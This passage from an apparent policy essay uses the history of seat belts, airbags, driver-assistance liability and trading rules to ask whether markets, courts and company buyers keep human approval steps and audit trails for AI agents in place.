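The backlash also hurt other safety measures. The same law gave Congress a chance to block any future rule on airbags, and later that year Congress ended incentive payments to states that passed seat-belt laws. Albaum, an insurance executive who sat on the board of an insurers' research institute that campaigned for airbags, thinks the interlock hampered airbag regulation for a decade. Opponents of airbags did use the interlock as an argument. An approval step that irritates people could similarly discredit better forms of oversight.

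### Airbags: from 10,000 cars to nearly all of them

General Motors planned to sell 100,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 model year and a million in the next. It sold about 10,000 in total. The company surveyed 475 people who had bought large 1975 Oldsmobiles, on which airbags were an option. About two thirds were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. A third said they would be very interested at $100, but only 1% at $300.

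General Motors' airbag sales weren't a fair test of demand. The company offered airbags only on large cars, just as the oil crisis was putting people off large cars. By its own account, it lost $250 on every airbag, so it had little reason to sell more. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) concluded that anyone marketing airbags would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let buyers dismiss them as poor value.

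Ford also sold few driver airbags at first, when it offered them on two ordinary family cars for 1986. The insurers' institute had expected about 17,500 sales that year. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749, at around $815 each, while Mercedes had sold out of its optional airbags.

The law had changed by then. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transport secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, starting with 10% of 1987 models and reaching all cars by 1990. Dole would drop the rule if states with two thirds of the population required people to wear belts, but too few states passed laws that met the conditions.

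Most carmakers began with automatic belts. The best of these ran along a motorised track, and in 1987 at least 95% of drivers in cars with motorised belts were wearing them, far more than with any other device. But people found automatic belts cumbersome, and those who forgot to fasten the separate lap belt could slide under the automatic one in a crash. Airbags soon replaced them. Over 500,000 new cars had driver airbags in the 1989 model year, 2.3 million did in 1990, and nearly all did by 1995.

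Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from the media and from friends. In one such crash, in Virginia in March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on and both drivers walked away. Chrysler built a television campaign around it. Mannering and Winston conclude that the market worked efficiently and doubt the value of safety regulation.

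The first half of the argument is convincing. Carmakers could have met the 1984 rule with automatic belts, so the rule can't explain why they switched to airbags. Congress didn't pass a law requiring airbags until December 1991, when millions of cars already had them. Europe had no such requirement, yet forecasters expected 40% to 50% of its new cars to have driver airbags by 1995. Volvo introduced side airbags for its 1995 models, though no law required them.

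The doubt about regulation is less convincing. Several potential suppliers had stopped work on airbags by 1975 because they saw no demand, and Albaum credits government contracts with sustaining a small industry in the early 1980s. Without the 1984 rule, carmakers might not have put enough airbags on the road for people to hear stories about them. Buyers then chose between two kinds of automatic protection, but the law already required one or the other.

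### Did the buyers become safer?

Sales also don't prove that a safety feature works. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Drivers who cared more about safety were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that people used the extra protection to drive faster.

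Only 16 accidents in the study's sample involved a definite injury, which is too few to rule out a real benefit. Insurance claims from 1990 do suggest a benefit. Drivers with airbags had 28% fewer moderate and severe injuries than drivers with automatic belts, after adjusting for car size.

Still, the study's two findings matter for AI. If careful shops are the first to buy a refund agent with an approval step, their low losses will make the step look more effective than it is. And if people trust a safeguard, they may take more risks, such as letting an agent access a live database because it has an automated permission check.

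### What crash tests let buyers compare

Crash tests let buyers compare how safe cars are, which they can't find out for themselves. A tester drives every model into the same barrier at the same speed and measures the forces on the same kind of dummy. NHTSA began publishing results of this kind in 1979 and later converted them into star ratings.

Europe provides some evidence that crash tests can affect sales. Around 1990, Europeans showed little interest in airbags, and in countries such as Germany and Britain nearly everyone already wore a seat belt. In 1991 a German car magazine compared crash tests of Mercedes cars with and without a driver airbag. Albaum reports that articles like this one showed readers that an airbag could help even people who wore belts. Two years later, carmakers in northern Europe were competing on airbags. Encouraging news from the United States was spreading at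 the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the tests alone.

Crash tests measure the protection from airbags better than the protection from seat belts, because the dummy always wears its belt. A car can therefore score well even if its owner never buckles up. A test of an AI product's approval step would have the same flaw if the vendor's best reviewer did the reviewing.

### Why airbags sold in 1990 and not in 1975

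Several things changed between General Motors' failure and Chrysler's success, and none of them is a complete explanation.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence that it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand grew as stories of survivors spread | Two thirds of the Oldsmobile buyers already had some awareness of the option |
| Price | Far more of those buyers were interested at $100 than at $300 | Ford's $815 option became a standard feature, so buyers still paid for it in the price of the car |
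| Income | Mercedes sold out while Ford struggled | By 1994, 91% of car models had airbags |
| Law | From 1987 carmakers had to start fitting automatic protection | Airbags also spread in Europe, without a law |
| Insurance | In 1988 one insurer cut injury premiums by 60% and paid a $300 bonus | Allstate offered 30% off similar premiums in 1973 |
| Norms | Every state had a child-seat law by 1985, and campaigns against drunk driving had grown | Belt use was still only 14% in 1984 |

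Airbags probably arrived when they did because the law forced carmakers to invest in automatic protection. Information probably explains why airbags beat automatic belts. Making airbags standard also seems to have mattered, because buyers no longer had to ask a sceptical dealer for a special order or decide whether a device that might never inflate was worth $815.

Insurance looks like the weakest of the six. Insurers offered discounts from the start, but only on the part of the premium that covers injuries. In 1988 two sets of insurance data still showed no real difference in injury costs between cars with and without airbags, so insurers were partly betting on future savings.

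### What the belt laws did

The decisive change for seat belts was laws requiring people to wear them. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a fine for not wearing one in the early 1970s, and belt use in its cities rose to 75%. In the first nine months, deaths of car occupants there fell by 24% compared with the same period a year earlier. In Ontario, use rose from 23% to 75% within two months of a 1976 law, then fell to 51% by June.

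In 1984, New York became the first American state to require adults to wear seat belts. Across 19 American cities, the share of drivers wearing belts rose from 14% that year to 42% in 1987 and 51% in 1991. Automatic belts account for some of the increase, and Albaum knows of no objective analysis that separates their effect from that of the laws. But later comparisons suggest that the laws mattered. The Transportation Research Board reports that belt use was 80% in places where police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, and 69% in states where they couldn't or where no law existed.

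Carmakers helped to pass these belt laws by lobbying hard for them, because enough of them would have exempted the industry from Dole's rule on automatic protection. Insurers and safety groups wanted both belt laws and automatic protection, so they worked to have the laws written in a way that wouldn't count towards the exemption. The public got both belt laws and airbags.

The fine and the interlock were both meant to get drivers to wear seat belts, but only the fine lasted. One reason may be that a fine still lets a driver move the car across a driveway unbuckled, and no one gets stranded by a broken sensor. Owners also can't disable police enforcement the way they could disconnect an interlock. But attitudes had also changed by the time fines were introduced. Legislators in at least twelve states considered belt laws in 1972 and passed none of them, so a national law might not have lasted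 either if it had come that early.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In one respect, the car evidence is discouraging for approval steps. Most drivers ignored seat belts for twenty years, even though a belt takes two seconds to fasten, doesn't slow the car down and could save the wearer's life. An approval step makes the shop wait and may protect a seller or a customer instead of the shop, so it is hard to expect people to read 500 refund requests.

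Businesses get better feedback than drivers, though. A driver may never have a serious crash, while a shop with a poor refund agent loses money every week, so the shop has more reason to keep its safeguard.

The interlock also differed from an approval step in that it overrode the driver's wishes, and many of its opponents objected to that. An approval step lets the user refuse, so people have less reason to object to it on principle. They may still object to being interrupted, as programmers did.

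Airbags are the more hopeful case, but they resemble automated permission checks and sandboxes more than approval steps, because they give the driver no decision to make. William Haddon, NHTSA's first head, came from public health and argued that safety measures work best when they don't need people's continued cooperation. Buyers seem to have agreed. The success of airbags suggests that a market can come to reward safe AI products, but not that it will reward products that keep people in charge, since a company could sell an agent that rarely makes mistakes and never consults anyone.

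AI products can also change faster than the cars on the road. Nearly all new American cars had airbags by 1995, but only 27% of the passenger vehicles on the road had them, because people keep cars for years. An AI vendor can change a default for all its users in one update. So a good safeguard could spread much faster than the airbag did, but an unpopular one could disappear before anyone has measured what it prevented.

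Finally, a law requiring human approval would be harder to enforce than a seat belt law. Police can see from the roadside whether a driver is wearing a belt, but nobody can see from outside whether a clerk has read a complaint before pressing "approve".

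## Does liability keep the human driver in control?

Carmakers already sell cars that steer and brake by themselves while a driver supervises, much as a clerk checks the refund agent. The law on who pays when a car hits somebody is far more settled than the law on AI agents. Driving can therefore show whether liability keeps people in charge of a machine and whether it keeps them attentive.

### Who watches and who pays

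SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. BMW's Level 3 system let drivers read emails in slow motorway traffic, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, don't need anyone to take over.

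Responsibility depends roughly on whether the driver or the car has to monitor the road. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for the car's mistakes, even if the system allows hands-free driving. At Level 3 and above, the manufacturer is liable, according to S&P Global.

In practice, either the driver or the maker can be liable at both Level 2 and Level 3. In Germany, a victim can claim from the owner's insurer at either level, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker. A Level 3 driver who ignores the signal to take over becomes responsible again. The maker of a Level 2 car may have to pay if a court finds the design defective.

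### What the maker gains from a watchful driver

Suppose crashes cost an average of 500 a year per car at both Level 2 and Level 3, and buyers will pay 300 a year more for Level 3, beyond the cost of the extra equipment. If the maker pays for every crash at Level 3 and for none at Level 2, a Level 3 car brings in 300 more a year but costs the maker 500 more, so the maker is better off selling Level 2 and leaving the driver in charge.

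The maker could also add attention monitoring to the Level 2 car, such as an eye-tracking camera with an alarm. Suppose this costs 100 a year and cuts crash losses by 200, but drivers, victims and insurers get all of the savings. The maker will add it only if the law requires it or buyers pay for it, and car buyers were slow to pay for seat belts and airbags.

Now suppose courts make the maker pay 60% of the losses at Level 2. The maker then pays 300 a year in crash losses for a Level 2 car, only 200 less than for a Level 3 car, so the Level 3 premium of 300 more than covers the difference. Monitoring also becomes worthwhile at Level 2, because it costs 100 and saves the maker 120 by cutting its share of the losses from 300 to 180.

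The table shows the maker's yearly result per car, compared with selling an unmonitored Level 2 car and paying for no crashes.

| Maker's share of Level 2 losses | Level 2, no monitoring | Level 2 with monitoring | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 45% | −225 | −235 | −200 |
| 60% | −300 | −280 | −200 |

Level 3 becomes the best choice once the maker's share passes 40%, while monitoring doesn't pay until the share passes 50%. With these numbers, a maker facing more liability would replace the supervising driver rather than monitor the driver better. Monitoring matters where Level 3 isn't available for the car or road, or if buyers don't much want Level 3. If the premium were only 100, Level 3 would come to −400, and the monitored Level 2 car would be the best product at a 60% share.

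The example assumes that the premium buyers will pay for a Level 3 car is fixed, which is questionable. Someone who buys one no longer has to cover 500 a year in crash losses, so they should be willing to pay up to 500 more for it. If every buyer reasoned this way, the liability rule would only move money between maker and buyer. The rule affects which cars get sold because buyers may overlook this saving, insurers may be slow to lower their rates, and a jury may award far more against a large company than a driver could pay.

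### Why Mercedes and BMW dropped Level 3

Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 systems but dropped them in 2026 in favour of supervised ones. BMW's Level 3 system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes's worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany, but only up to 40 mph (64 km/h) in the United States, where it worked in two states. BMW's supervised replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h if they watch the road, and it changes lanes after they confirm with a glance.

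The supervised system is also much cheaper. Electrive expected it to cost about €1,450 in the BMW 7 Series, compared with €6,000 for Level 3. A driver who kept the car for five years and spent 50 hours a year in slow motorway traffic would have paid about €18 extra for each hour they could look away from the road.

The companies themselves mostly cited demand and cost. BMW's head of research and development said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed both the value to customers and American regulation, which requires certification state by state. Stellantis, which shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, blamed cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest.

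None of them blamed liability, though a carmaker has little to gain from announcing that it doesn't want to pay for its own system's crashes. Mercedes's plans are better evidence that liability wasn't the main obstacle. The company is developing a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph and a driverless Level 4 car, which it is already testing in Abu Dhabi, even though it would be liable for both.

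Liability may still have contributed to the other problems. S&P Global attributes the speed caps and narrow conditions partly to manufacturers being liable while Level 3 is on. A driver reading emails can't catch a sudden failure, so the car also needs backup steering, braking and power, which Mercedes's supervised system lacks. Low speeds and expensive hardware make the product hard to sell.

But regulators limited these systems too. International rules have only recently allowed Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, and few countries have put the change into national law. Cheaper sensors and wider approval could bring Level 3 back without any change in liability. S&P Global expects Level 3 to return slowly, with supervised systems growing much faster until 2030.

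Competition has kept a person watching the road in these cars, at least for now, apparently because the first alternative was expensive and could rarely be used. There is little sign that drivers wanted to keep supervising.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more than BMW's system, handling city streets as well as motorways, but it is still Level 2. It costs $99 a month in the United States. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimates that he uses it about 95% of the time. His Uber driving score, which tracks things like braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98%. He is not a typical owner, though, and the score measures how smoothly the car drives, not whether he would notice if it made a mistake.

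Tesla sells the system partly to people who may find it hard to supervise. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to run errands and visit her family. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes a trial lawyer who says that people with slow reactions or poor sight are bad backups for the software. Tesla warns that the system can't replace an attentive driver.

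Federal regulators are investigating crashes in which Teslas ran red lights with their driver-assistance system on. They initially identified six, four of which involved injuries. They want to know whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. A driver who gets one second's notice is still fully responsible under the law, despite having almost no effective control.

A driving system's name affects how closely people supervise it. Tesla added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In October 2026 it renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) found that little else had changed on Tesla's German website, where it still told buyers that the car would drive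 them almost anywhere under their supervision. Germany also wants the system to go no more than 10% over the speed limit, while the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows 50%.

In the worked example, a maker would profit most from a car that buyers value like Level 3 but courts treat as Level 2, because it would earn much of the 300 premium and pay for few of the crashes. Whether Tesla can keep such a position depends on how often courts make it pay for crashes.

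### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the more basic of Tesla's Level 2 systems. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

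The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides agreed on. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake.

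Tesla also had plenty of warning about McGee. In three months the car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had one strikeout and five audible warnings on the final drive. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane rural road.

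In August 2025, a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled separately.

The case was unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that most American states award nothing to someone who was mainly at fault. If McGee had died and fault had been split the same way, 67–33, his family would have got nothing in most states. Drivers' deaths therefore put little financial pressure on the maker, even though drivers are the largest group of victims.

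In the worked example, monitoring that costs 100 would save a maker with a 33% share only 66 a year. But punitive damages brought Tesla's total bill to $243 million, about 1.9 times all the compensation in the case. If awards on that scale covered more than about 27% of crash losses, and the maker paid nothing for the rest, monitoring would save the maker more than it costs. If the courts capped punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, that threshold would rise to about 38%. Few crashes lead to a verdict, but the threat of one can raise the amount a maker pays to settle.

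The award may still be overturned or reduced. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least impose the three-times cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driver assistance died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again.

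The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that few cars had in 2019: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that makers who fear such verdicts will abandon new technology that would save lives.

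The first two features were uncommon, but General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera and map limits since 2017. How serious the warning about abandoned technology is depends on the technology. A research executive at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' body that campaigned for airbags, told Motor1 in *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute's data show no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. If makers stopped offering those, drivers would lose a convenience. Automatic emergency braking is different because front crash prevention halves front-to-rear collisions. Makers might hesitate to improve it if they could be sued over every crash it failed to stop.

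Other cases have put less pressure on Tesla's designs. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026) reports that the company settled another Autopilot suit in September 2026, just before a jury could decide it. A settlement costs a maker money but produces no finding about what it should have built. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims. That leaves customers to hire lawyers on their own, which few will do over a $99 subscription.

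### How well do cars check their drivers?

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems from nine carmakers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, and gave none its top rating of good.

The testers covered the camera and the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel. With hands-free systems, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. They timed how long each system took to respond. To score well on reminders, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and escalate before 20. Lexus's best system began its alerts after four seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven other systems hadn't given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel a quarter of a mile.

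| What IIHS rated | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver starts or confirms lane changes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Most of the cars had a good approval step (the first row), but they were much worse at checking whether the person giving approval was looking at the road. The refund shop had the same gap between nominal and effective control.

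To earn a good score on emergency procedures, a car also had to stop an unresponsive driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system met every requirement in that category. A lockout rule like this could have kept McGee from clearing his strikeouts by shifting into Park and back.

The IIHS expected rapid improvement, partly because software updates could fix some of the problems. No new round of ratings has tested this. In January 2026 its ratings table still listed only the original 14 systems, and its news releases from May to October don't mention any others. Some cars have changed, though. Tesla now uses a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching, whereas earlier versions relied on them to touch the steering wheel.

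Tesla began to rely mainly on the camera in 2024, before the Benavides verdict, so the verdict can't have caused that change. Years of lawsuits and a December 2023 recall over driver attention may have contributed. Tesla may also have found that drivers disliked the steering-wheel reminders. A camera that doesn't bother an attentive driver is easier to sell, so competition and safety might favour the same design here.

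### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can play a similar role for automated systems. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

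One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame for misreading the situation, but a light in the control room had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to handle a confusing emergency with little recent practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

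McGee only partly fits the description. Tesla blamed "a distracted driver", Fortune (2025) reported, and he was distracted. He had a clear view and enough time, and he had pressed the accelerator himself. Blaming the driver is sometimes correct. In a later crash that killed a woman in her Texas home, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

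The idea fits better when a system has driven well for months and then suddenly makes a mistake. By then the driver has learned to expect no mistakes, and people are bad at watching for rare events. If the law still makes that driver pay, the maker has a reason to keep a person in the seat whether or not that person helps. Liability would then help a human-control feature survive without making it effective.

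One alternative to removing the driver is to share the liability. A maker that pays part of the losses from Level 2 crashes gains whenever an alert driver prevents one, so it has a reason to keep drivers alert. Drivers would still have good reasons to watch the road, including their own lives. The 2024 ratings are consistent with this argument, because most of the rated cars monitored their drivers badly and were designed when juries had hardly ever made a maker pay for a Level 2 crash. But the ratings can't show that more liability would have led to better monitoring, since there is no comparable country or period with shared liability to compare them with.

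Shared liability also makes it more attractive to remove the driver altogether. Someone worried, as Elish is, about unfair blame might welcome that, because nobody can blame a passenger for failing to brake. But people who want humans to stay in control of machines would see it as a loss, unless the machine drives better.

### The British approach

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in. A company must take responsibility for how each such car drives. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must still take over when given proper notice and remains responsible for things like insurance. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then claim from the maker.

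This protects people who have stopped watching because the car signaled that they could. It does much less for a Level 2 driver, who remains responsible even if using the system has made them inattentive. The law also preserves the steep increase in the maker's costs from supervised to self-driving cars, so makers have the same reason as in the worked example to keep their cars just short of self-driving.

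The Act does make it an offence to market such cars in a way that could confuse people about whether they can drive themselves, so a maker would find it harder to charge Level 3 prices for a Level 2 product. In America, six years after a woman had died, the Benavides jury weighed how Tesla had promoted Autopilot. The British rule, if enforced, could stop a misleading advertisement before anyone relies on it. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

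### From drivers to clerks

A clerk who approves refunds is in a similar position to a Level 2 driver, and often a worse one. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up. A clerk with only ten seconds per case can't catch a wrong payment so easily, yet the audit trail will record that the clerk approved it.

The best-known case about an AI product and a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could book a flight at once and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused him the discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt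 should have checked one part of the website against another.

The decision isn't binding on other courts, but it puts the cost of a wrong reply on the company that used the chatbot instead of the customer who trusted it. That gives the company a reason, though perhaps not a strong one, to have someone check the replies. Suppose checking a reply costs C$1 and each wrong reply costs a customer C$812. If every wronged customer claimed, checking would save the company money whenever more than one reply in 812 was wrong. If only one in 50 claimed, a wrong reply would cost the company about C$16 on average, so checking would save money only when more than about one reply in 16 was wrong.

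The EU's new product liability directive will make it easier to claim against software makers. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely, which gives vendors a reason to keep good logs.

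The directive also limits how far a vendor can use an approval step to avoid liability. If a defective product and a third party's mistake together cause harm, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. So if a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose because of a defect and a tired nurse approves it, the patient can claim the full amount from the system's maker. The maker may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. It can ask for a reduction if the victim was also at fault, which might apply to someone who approved an obviously dangerous action by their own AI agent.

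These rules don't cover most of a refund agent's mistakes. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. A shop that wrongly pays out $180 has lost only money, and a programmer whose agent deletes a company's database has lost data used for work. For those losses, the contract between the vendor and the business usually decides who pays. If it makes the business responsible for reviewing every action, the vendor has a good reason to keep the approval step but much less reason to check whether people can use it properly.

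## Do company buyers keep approval steps and audit trails alive?

A programmer who dislikes an approval step can usually switch it off with one key press. In a large company, security staff, lawyers and auditors have to accept a product before anyone may use it. These reviewers don't lose time to the approval step, and they have to explain what went wrong if an agent sends money to the wrong account. They should therefore want more control than users do, but they rarely watch the work itself, so they depend on records of it.

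### How a company buys an AI agent

Suppose a retail chain wants to buy the refund agent. Its security staff find out which systems the agent can reach and insist on limits, such as access to orders but not to payroll. The vendor fills in a questionnaire on matters such as whether the product logs every action and whether a person can approve payments. The lawyers then negotiate who has to review the agent's work and who pays for its mistakes. After the purchase, an administrator turns on approval for refunds over $100 and stops clerks from turning it off. Months later, an auditor compares a sample of refunds with the company's policy.

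| Stage | What it creates demand for | Test of survival it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Limits on what the agent can reach | Offered |
| Questionnaire | A log and an approval step the vendor can point to | Offered |
| Contract | Named responsibility for reviewing, and access to records | Offered |
| Administrator settings | A way to lock the approval step | On by default |
| Audit | A record of who approved what | Used |

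No stage checks for effectiveness, the fourth test. If an auditor pulls 50 refunds from the log and finds a clerk's name beside each one, the auditor learns only that clerks pressed the button. Few purchasing processes require a test with planted errors to see whether clerks catch them.

There is more evidence about what vendors sell to companies than about what companies ask for. Anthropic's *Claude Code on Console to Enterprise migration*, a guide for customers moving from developer accounts to its Enterprise plan, lists audit logs and a setting that turns off automated permission checks among the features customers gain. Vendors presumably use these features to sell a more expensive plan because large buyers care about them. But a small shop may then get less of an audit trail than a bank.

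European public bodies can use model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, that cover logging and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, so they show what careful buyers could demand but not what most buyers do demand.

Companies that use generative AI seem to vary widely in how much of its output they review. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less. The answers date from 2024 and concern the review of AI-generated content, not the approval of actions taken by AI.

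### What the rules require

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

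Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. A clerk who is allowed to reject a refund but gets a warning for slowing the queue arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

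These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the most consequential change in the amending law, which took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

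Companies therefore have sixteen more months to choose products and form habits before the oversight rules apply to them. The refund agent will probably never be covered by these rules, because paying refunds isn't on the high-risk list.

The US federal government has used its position as a buyer to support human oversight of AI. Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office cover civilian agencies. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they also have to give people harmed by a decision a way to appeal. Under M-25-22, agencies are to write contracts that let them meet these requirements.

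Appeals give control to someone who is neither the buyer nor the vendor. A shop has little reason to pay for a person to review refusals, but an agency that must offer appeals needs staff who can reverse decisions, so it will prefer a vendor whose product lets them do that. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for managing AI. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and keep improving. Its list of controls includes event logs, at least while a system is in use. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI rather than any one product, so a vendor could hold it while selling an agent that never asks for approval.

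### An older rule for automated trading

Stock markets faced a similar problem when trading became automated. Some brokers let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange, a practice known as naked access. Checks took time, and these customers competed on speed, so a broker that checked every order was at a disadvantage.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission ended this in 2010 with the market access rule. A broker must have automatic controls that reject orders that would exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. The broker generally has to control these limits itself, so customers can't loosen them. It must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive has to certify them.

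The rule removed the commercial advantage of skipping the checks, but it didn't guarantee that they worked. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The Commission also found the chief executive's certification defective because it stated that the firm had processes for complying but didn't certify that the controls complied.

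Knight had a record of the problem and sign-off from top management, but neither stopped any trades, whereas a working limit on the total value of orders would have. The $12 million penalty was under 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the loss was probably the stronger lesson for other brokers.

None of these rules generally requires a person to approve each action:

| Rule | In force | When a person must approve |
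|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 | Two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions |
| M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | The agency decides what oversight suits the use |
| M-25-22 | For tenders since about October 2025 | No general requirement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, since December 2023 | The company decides |
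| Market access rule | Since 2011 | Automatic limits instead of approval |

### The delayed default in Claude Code

Claude Code is a direct test of whether company buyers keep an approval step in use. When Anthropic made automated permission checks the default in August 2026, it kept the approval step as the default for its Enterprise plan, its programming interface and the cloud platforms that resell its models. It said the delay gave administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to switch these customers too in the coming month. Administrators could already choose to make the automated checks their default.

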